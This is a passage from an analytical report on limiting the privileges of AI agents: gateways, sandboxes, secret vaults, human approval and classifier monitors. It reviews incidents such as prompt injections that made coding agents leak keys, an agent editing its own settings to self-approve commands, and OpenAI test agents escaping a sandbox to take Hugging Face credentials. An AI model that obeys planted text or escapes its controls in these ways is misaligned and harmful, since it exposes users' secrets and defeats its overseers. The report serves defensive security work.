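*Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) describes draft rules for building such questions from MCP tool calls. In its example, the user's name comes from the token, the action from the tool's name, and the resource from the arguments. An attacker who misleads the model can therefore change the order number but not the user's name. A tool can also declare its own mapping. If a refund tool's mapping left out the card number, no policy could check it, so a company should review the mapping when it approves the tool.

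One weak point of the interface, which the standard acknowledges, is that the decision point has to trust the gateway to supply correct facts and carry out the decision. A faulty gateway could request approval for £38 and then send £3,800. Gazitt and colleagues recommend that the decision point authenticate the gateway, partly because an attacker could otherwise work out the company's rules by sending many test requests. The decision point may also sign its answers so that a proxy between the two can't change a "no" to a "yes".

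A gateway can put several questions in one message and have the decision point stop at the first refusal, which would suit an agent that submits a ten-step plan. But the standard treats the questions as independent, so ten approvals don't mean that the steps are safe together. Tallam points out that a decision point that keeps no record of the session can't block a dangerous combination, such as reading confidential files and then sending a message outside the company.

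The decision point also needs current facts. Olivier suggests using shared security signals to supply recent changes, AuthZEN to carry the decision, and Transaction Tokens to pass it on to other services inside an application.

### Where to enforce the decision

A company can put an enforcement point in the agent software, at a gateway, in the operating system or at the resource itself.

| Place | Information available there | What gets past it |
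|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The user's request, the conversation and every proposed tool call | Programs that the agent starts, and any attacker who takes over the software |
| Gateway | The tool, arguments, user and agent for each call that passes through it | Calls that take another route |
| Operating-system sandbox | Every file the agent opens and every connection it makes, including from scripts it writes | Harmful requests to a permitted service |
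| Resource | The current state of the record, and requests from every route | Harmful combinations with actions in other systems |

The sandbox and the gateway cover each other's main weakness. Suppose the refund agent can run scripts and finds an old payment key in a file. It can then write a script that calls the payment system directly, leaving no record at the gateway. A sandbox that permits connections only to the gateway blocks that call. But the sandbox can't distinguish a £38 refund from a £3,800 one, because both are encrypted traffic to an approved address.

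Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about its coding agent, describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain. Developers have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation.

Even when every call passes through a gateway, the gateway can hold more access than a single request needs. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, Amazon's gateway for agents runs under one role, which has to cover everything the tools behind it need. If the shop puts order lookup, refunds and supplier records behind the same gateway, its role covers all three, whoever is asking. A service that checks only the gateway's role can't distinguish a request made for Maya from one made for Tom. The gateway then becomes a confused deputy, and a single mistake in its rules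 gives one employee's agent another employee's access.

AWS recommends narrowing the role to what the tools need and setting up separate authentication for different tools. The gateway should also pass on the user's identity so that each service can apply that user's limits. The final check then happens at the resource, which has the most recent information. If another clerk refunded order 4471 a second earlier, only the payment system is certain to have the record.

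Access policies also need protection, because an agent with permission to edit them could grant itself more permissions. AWS advises setting a permission boundary for every agent role, which limits the role's permissions even if somebody changes its policy.

Tallam proposes making each decision once, with the full context, and having the network, identity, endpoint and data systems all carry it out. If any of the four can't confirm its part, the action doesn't go ahead. This avoids four systems deciding separately from partial information, but all four would carry out a wrong decision. Besides allowing or refusing a request, the decision point could reduce the agent's permissions, change the arguments, wait for a condition, ask a person or reverse an action already taken. For example, it could cut the £50 refund to the £38 the customer paid. Tallam has tested the core of the policy software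 but not the complete design with a live agent.

### An experiment with a secrets vault

The broker exists because of what happens when a model receives a secret. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe the danger in five stages:

1. Introduction: somebody pastes an API key into a chat, or a developer puts it in the agent's instructions.
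2. Propagation: the system copies the key into its conversation history, logs, memory and generated code.
3. Trigger: planted text or an ordinary mistake causes the model to reveal or misuse the key.
4. Execution: the key permits reading, deleting or publishing data.
5. Persistence: a thief uses the key elsewhere, long after the conversation has ended.

If no reusable key ever enters the model's text or the agent's working environment, the first two stages can't happen. The fourth still can, because an agent that never holds a key can ask the broker to delete a folder, and the broker will supply the authority if the rules allow it.

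On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, which works in this way. The agent's code receives the name of a connector, such as "GitHub", and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's own web address. They ran two experiments in the platform's sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, a source of economic data. For each probe, they wrote down the expected result in advance. These are the main ones:

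| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub with no credential in the code | GitHub accepted the request and recognised the account |
| Search 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations | No credentials found |
| Call three echo services, which return whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Call OpenAI's API, which had no connector | OpenAI refused because there was no credential |
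| Ask two cloud platforms' internal addresses for a machine identity | No reply within six seconds |

The 16 probes that were scored for security all had the expected result. The successful GitHub call shows that the vault was supplying a working credential while the other probes failed to find one.

The FRED experiment, however, never showed the vault providing a usable key, so finding no key elsewhere proves less. The vault's settings put the key in the wrong part of the request, and FRED replied that it had received no key. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure is not among the 16. They do report it, as evidence that storing keys in one place doesn't ensure that anyone has configured them correctly.

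All five researchers work at Corvic AI, and they tested their employer's product in their own account. They chose the probes, the settings and the definition of success, and the company benefits from a good result. No outsider has repeated the work. To their credit, they report the failed connector and list many things they didn't verify, including the encryption, the separation between customers and the completeness of the audit log. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the design can work for one connector on one day, but weak evidence that the product is secure.

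The probes were also code and did not attack a model. The researchers say the most valuable next step is to plant an instruction and see whether a misled agent misuses the GitHub connector. The probes also did not cover redirects, where an approved address forwards the request to another, or approved services that an attacker has taken over. Either might expose a credential in a way these probes would have missed.

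The paper's own estimates also suggest that the vault solves only part of the problem. It scores each of eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, for a maximum of 25. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, planted instructions fell from 25 to 12, and a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions, but the small drop for the connector makes sense because hiding a key doesn't narrow what it permits.

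### When does human approval help?

A decision point can also require a person's approval before it allows a request. This is most useful when the person has information that the software lacks. Priya may have heard that Harlow delivered the wrong paper, which no check of amounts and account numbers would detect. Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), recommends that people review, approve and monitor what agents do.

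The evidence on everyday approvals is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model, the classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic gives the totals and the disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

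| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even when the testers were fresh, they missed most of the dangerous commands. Sending people fewer prompts may not be enough if the prompts are hard to judge. Most people learn little from reading a long shell command, but they can easily question "pay £1,240 to an account that differs from Harlow's record".

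Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. The result also covers only routine coding prompts, and may not apply to a manager who approves four payments a day.

A company can ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, an approach that NIST mentions under the name "flight plans". Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that its agent presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections were presumably about the proposed work and not safety, but they still show that users were reading the plans. The enforcement point then has to compare each call with the approved plan, because text that the agent reads during the task could cause it to depart from the plan.

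Another option is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Kenney and colleagues list money transfers, deletion, publication outside the company, changes to permissions and bulk exports. A draft that the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June would standardise how agents obtain these approvals. When an agent attempts a large supplier payment, the decision point refuses for now and specifies the approval required. The agent keeps a reference to the request and can continue with other work. After the manager approves, the decision point evaluates the payment again with the approval as one of the facts, so the approval can't override a rule against paying an account that has since changed.

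The classifier in auto mode is a third kind of check, between a fixed rule and a person. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so planted text on a web page can't reach it directly. The shop would weaken this protection if it passed customers' complaints to the agent as user messages, because the classifier would then read Carl's text too.

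An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful review of important systems. An independent company tried 720 planted-instruction attacks, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without it, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the classifier's protection.

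A classifier seems a better default than asking a tired person about every command. It can still make mistakes, so it should work within fixed limits on what the agent can reach.

### Delay, a valuable target and the audit log

Tallam's test software made each rule-based decision in less than ten microseconds, although a network call to a separate decision point takes far longer. A person takes minutes, as Priya did with the Harlow payment.

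Models fall in between, so Anthropic uses its classifier selectively. Reading files and editing them within a project need no check. Other actions get a quick yes-or-no judgement, and only flagged actions get slower reasoning. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, the quick judgement flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower step reduced this to 0.4%. The agent can usually find another way after a wrong refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

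A more serious risk is that a thief who breaks into the broker may find the keys for every service, whereas before the shop had a broker, a thief who broke into the refund agent found only that agent's key. In 2024, Hugging Face told users to replace their credentials after detecting unauthorised access to secrets stored on its platform. The shop can reduce the risk by having the broker request short-lived tokens where services support them, so that it stores few permanent keys. It could also run separate brokers for customer service and accounts. The people who administer a broker should have only narrow, temporary access, like the agents that use it.

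A broker or gateway is also a good place to keep the audit log. An agent that writes its own log can leave things out, and an attacker who controls the agent can change the entries. The gateway can record each request before passing it on, in a store that the agent cannot write to. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published with agencies in allied countries, treats accountability as a separate category of risk, alongside excessive privilege.

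Each log entry can include a hash of the previous one, which makes changes noticeable. If somebody edits the entry for Maya's refund, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a system that this administrator can't change.

David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. A full log would help an investigator find the planted sentence behind a bad refund, but it would also create another copy of every customer's complaint. Kenney and colleagues would remove credentials and signed web addresses, and keep the connector's name, the decision and a number that links related entries. The shop could keep this shorter record for years and delete the full text after a few weeks.

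ASD (2026) also advises organisations to monitor agents while they work and to have a way to interrupt them. Refused requests deserve particular attention because an attacker usually needs several attempts to find wording that works. A run of failed calls from the refund agent may be the shop's first sign of an attempted attack.

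## What do incidents and field data show?

Researchers tested systems such as Progent and the Corvic vault against attacks they had chosen themselves. Attacks on products in everyday use show which weaknesses outsiders find, although the published cases are not a random sample.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) analyses eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agents Devin and Cursor. In each one, text from an attacker misled the model. For each attack, the paper names the security principles the product violated and suggests a defence.

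Their list includes least privilege and complete mediation. It also includes tamper resistance, meaning an attacker can't alter the parts of a system that enforce its rules, and secure information flow, which restricts where data may go after a program has read it. The last principle, "human weak link", requires designers to plan for mistakes by the people who approve or configure things.

| Principle | Attacks marked in the paper's summary table | Attacks marked there or named in the descriptions |
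|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | 2 | 2 |

The seventh case of missing least privilege is an attack on ChatGPT's desktop app. Text in a document or on a website planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. The case is described as one of excessive privilege because the app could contact any server at any time, whatever the user had asked for.

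Seven out of eleven is not a reliable basis for estimating that least privilege would prevent 64% of attacks, because the paper gives no rule for choosing the cases and ten of them come from the blog of one co-author, Johann Rehberger. In an earlier paper, Christodorescu and colleagues used the same eleven cases to illustrate the variety of vulnerabilities and did not test whether their proposed defences would have worked.

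The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers decided which principles applied, and some cases could fit more than one. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, which let it approve its own commands. The researchers classify this as a failure of tamper resistance, but an ordinary coding task doesn't need permission to edit that file, so this looks like a failure of least privilege too. The principle of secure information flow fits every prompt injection, because information has flowed where it shouldn't whenever a stranger's text changes what an agent does. It therefore does little to distinguish one prompt injection from another.

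None of the five principles concerns time, but in four of the cases the attacker could obtain a credential: API keys from Claude Code, cloud credentials from Cursor, stored secrets from Devin and a login token from DeepSeek. Expiry would have limited how long these credentials worked after the leak. It would have helped less with the ChatGPT attack, where the harm continued because the planted instruction stayed in the app's memory.

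### Defences in six open-source agents

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security, 60 of which propose defences, and then examines which defences six open-source agents include. The table shows the four kinds of defence closest to least privilege and least persistence. "Yes" includes partial support.

| Agent | Type | Identity management | Credential management | Access control | Privilege separation |
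|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Coding | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Coding | No | No | No | No |
| OpenHands | Coding | No | No | No | Yes |
| Browser Use | Web | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nanobrowser | Web | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skyvern | Web | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the six managed the agent's identity, and only the three web agents managed credentials. Browser Use replaces secrets with placeholders before text reaches the model's provider, and fills in the real values only on websites the user lists. Nanobrowser removes items such as card numbers, and Skyvern hides one-time passwords. These methods hide secrets, but they don't limit what a secret permits or make it expire sooner.

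Codex came closest to combining the two principles. It runs commands in a sandbox that limits them to the working folder and blocks the network. If a command needs more access, the agent asks the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. This resembles just-in-time access, though it relies on a kind of prompt that users tend to approve without reading. Gemini CLI asks before running any command that isn't on its approved list, but users can save an approval, which turns it into a standing privilege.

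Kim and colleagues chose their six agents as illustrations, so the results can't show how common these defences are. They inspected versions from 2025, and the developers have kept changing the agents since then. A company might also add an identity system or a gateway around an agent that has neither. The results are better evidence of what a developer gets by default, and they agree with what Dantuluri and Sundi found in three toolkits for building agents.

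Kim and colleagues also traced five reported vulnerabilities in AutoGPT, a popular autonomous agent. In one, a misled agent could overwrite the file that configured its container, the closed environment in which it ran. The developers prevented this by making the file read-only, which removed a permission the agent didn't need. Planted text could still get the agent to try to overwrite the file.

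Another repair involved a rule that allowed more than it appeared to. AutoGPT had a list of permitted commands but checked only the first word of each line, so a forbidden command could run if it followed a permitted one on the same line. Kim and colleagues add that a model might combine commands this way without any attacker, simply because the task is complicated.

### Two coding agents that leaked keys

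Both of these cases date from August 2025. Security researchers reported them as vulnerabilities, and Christodorescu and colleagues name no victims.

In Claude Code, instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to read API keys from a local settings file and send them to an outsider. Anthropic required the user's approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly left one network command off the list. Narrower permissions would have changed the outcome, either by denying the agent access to the file of keys or by requiring approval for that command.

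Only having the stolen keys expire sooner would have helped. The theft happened while the agent was working, so having the agent's own access expire sooner would have made no difference.

The Cursor attack began with a malicious ticket in Jira, a service for tracking work. The ticket could lead the agent to reveal secrets from the project's code and even the developer's AWS credentials, which were stored elsewhere on the computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the Jira connection or for the whole agent.

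The researchers propose limiting the agent to the folders it is working on. That would have protected the AWS credentials but not secrets inside the project, which the agent would still be allowed to read. To protect those, the company would have to move them out of the code or use keys that expire before a thief can use them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a harder test, because it involved several credentials and no outside attacker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing models on hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. The agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the exercises.

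Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. This fits Yang and colleagues' laboratory finding that agents turn to more powerful tools after ordinary ones fail.

The dates and credentials below come from OpenAI's blog post and the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The last two columns are judgements based on those facts, not OpenAI's findings.

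| Credential | What it allowed | Would narrower scope have helped? | Would a shorter life have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login for the package service, misused on 26 June | Reading, until a flaw turned it into administrator access | Not much, since its intended scope was already narrow | No, because the agents needed it for current work |
| Tokens for the rebuilt package service, issued on 9 July | Limited access for one year | It did help, since later attempts to turn them into administrator access failed | Probably not, because the service issued them without a login |
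| 14 Hugging Face users' tokens, found on 10 July | Write access to those users' accounts | Probably | Probably |
| Hugging Face's production credentials, taken on 11 and 12 July | Access to databases, messaging, code and cloud services | Partly, by limiting how far the agents could spread | Only a little |
| The package service's signing key, taken on 13 July | Creating administrator credentials | No | Only if the company had replaced the key first |

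The 14 users' tokens are the best case for both principles. They were in a public dataset and still worked when an agent found them. If they had expired an hour after their owners created them, they would almost certainly have been useless by then. Nearly 19 hours passed before the agents used this access to extract the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers, so even revoking the tokens later that day might have blocked this route. Read-only tokens would not have let the agents upload the file that began the attack on the servers.

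However, removing these 14 tokens might not have kept the agents out, because they had already used two other Hugging Face accounts in May.

Once the agents were on the servers, credential expiry offered much less protection. They posted production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first secrets leaked, so a one-hour token could still have been valid. They could also run commands on the servers and might have collected each replacement token as it arrived. Narrower permissions would have been more useful at this stage, because each server's credentials would have given access to fewer other systems.

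Slow detection made long-lived credentials more dangerous. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the production secrets leaked. Hugging Face noticed sooner and publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked, it learned that they had already been revoked.

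Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the escape from OpenAI's test environment to failures of least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow. The agents had no direct internet access, but the package service did, and they got it to make requests for them. The service was in effect a confused deputy. Its internet access was meant only for downloading packages, but nothing limited it to that.

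Their explanation is reasonable, but it makes least privilege hard to refute, because after almost any break-in an investigator can find a permission that turned out to be too broad. A fairer test is whether the company could have seen beforehand that the permission was too broad. OpenAI could have questioned the package service's internet access without knowing about the flaws in its software. Predicting that a reading account could become an administrator account would have been much harder.

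OpenAI concludes that least privilege remains vital but that companies should not assume any single control is fully robust. It is now restricting network access, putting risky code in stronger sandboxes and monitoring its models' reasoning more widely. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI developed that monitoring with knowledge of this attack, so the estimate may overstate how well it would detect a different one.

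Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which focuses on how the agents worked together. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't confirm OpenAI's account of the misused login in June or the access to its own systems on 19 July.

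### Harm within granted permissions

An attack on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, required no stolen key or broken rule. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asked the agent to look into a GitHub issue. A malicious link there led the agent to an attacker's page, which contained instructions to open the settings on another website where the user was already logged in, copy the user's personal details and paste them into a box.

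The agent's credential was the user's existing login session, which gave it the user's access to that website. The agent stayed within its permissions, which were to open pages, read them and type into forms. The researchers don't list least privilege among the principles violated. A shorter session would have helped only if it had expired before the agent reached the site.

Stricter least privilege would have stopped this attack, because the task concerned GitHub and a permission calculated for it would have excluded the other website. But suppose the user had asked the agent to copy a delivery address from an account page into a GitHub comment for a colleague. The agent would then need access to both sites, and planted text could get it to post the address in a public comment instead. A permission covering GitHub comments in general would allow every step. A permission limited to the exact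 discussion would help, but only if the user had specified which discussion to use.

Even a perfect permission list would not have stopped one attack from 2024. Some command-line tools display a model's answer in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Terminals treat certain hidden characters as instructions. An attacker could plant text that got the model to include these characters in its answer, and could then change the user's clipboard or leak data. The attack required only the model's permission to return text. The tool could not work without that permission, and the model needed it at the moment of the attack, so granting it only when needed would not have helped. The remedy is to remove the dangerous characters before displaying the answer.

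For cases like the Operator attack, the researchers recommend information flow control, in which the system would label the personal details as private and refuse to send anything with that label to an outsider. Language models make this difficult because they combine everything they read. If an agent has read one private page, the system may have to treat all its later output as private, including a harmless reply to a colleague. The researchers consider this problem unsolved.

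### Do over-privileged systems have more incidents?

The most striking survey figures come from Teleport (2026), a company that sells identity and access software. It announced them on 17 February in a press release for its report *The 2026 State of AI in Enterprise Infrastructure Security*, which is based on interviews with 205 security chiefs, security architects and platform leaders. The research took place in December 2025 and covered organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees (InfoQ, 2026).

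| Finding | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Had AI running in production infrastructure | 92% |
| Had an AI-related security incident, or strongly suspected one | 59% |
| Gave AI more access than a person in the same role | 70% |
| Gave AI "significantly more" access | 19% |
| Incident rate with over-privileged AI | 76% |
| Incident rate with least-privilege controls | 17% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* quotes Teleport's claim that over-privileged AI was the "single most predictive factor" it found for AI-related incidents. The 4.5 in the title is the ratio of two incident rates, 76% and 17%.

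The lower rate of 17% probably reflects incidents at only about ten organisations. This assumes that the over-privileged group is the 70% who gave AI more access than a person, or about 144 organisations, which leaves 61 in the other group. The assumption is plausible because these numbers are consistent with the overall rate of 59%. Even with groups this small, chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a wide gap, so the main doubt is about its cause.

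Companies that use AI heavily may grant it more access, and may also have more incidents simply because they have more systems that can fail. A security chief who has just dealt with an incident also has good reason to examine the AI's permissions and conclude that they were too broad, while one who has had no incidents may never have checked. Each organisation answered both questions at the same time, so the survey can't establish whether the broad access came before the incident. The survey also counts strongly suspected incidents, and an AI-related incident need not have involved excessive access.

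Teleport also found that organisations confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of less confident ones, according to BriefGlance's *Teleport Report*, a short summary. The confident organisations may have had more incidents because they used more AI, not because they were confident. Differences in AI use could also account for part of the gap between 76% and 17%.

Heavy users would have to be very unevenly split between the two groups to explain the whole gap. Suppose permissions had no effect, and that 80% of heavy users had incidents compared with 10% of light users. To produce Teleport's figures, heavy users would have to make up about 94% of the over-privileged group but only 10% of the other group. That split is possible but extreme. Excessive access probably does cause some of the extra incidents, for the reasons the leaked keys and the Hugging Face attack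 illustrate, but the survey can't show how many.

Teleport, the sponsor, also has an interest in the findings, because it blames static credentials for much of the excess access and sells an alternative to them. BriefGlance reports that 67% of organisations relied on static credentials and only 3% used automated controls to govern what AI does. Those figures suggest that neither principle was common practice at the end of 2025, but they come from one vendor's interviews and shouldn't be applied to all companies.

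Neither Teleport nor the researchers who collected the attacks or inspected the six agents ran a controlled comparison of similar agents with different permissions. A company could do this by randomly assigning half its agents to narrow, expiring access and leaving the rest under its usual rules. It would then record incidents, unfinished tasks and requests for more access in both groups.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 2% of agents normally had a serious incident each year and the new limits halved that rate, the company would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller companies could instead count refused requests and near misses, which happen more often. But they would have to show that fewer near misses meant fewer serious incidents.
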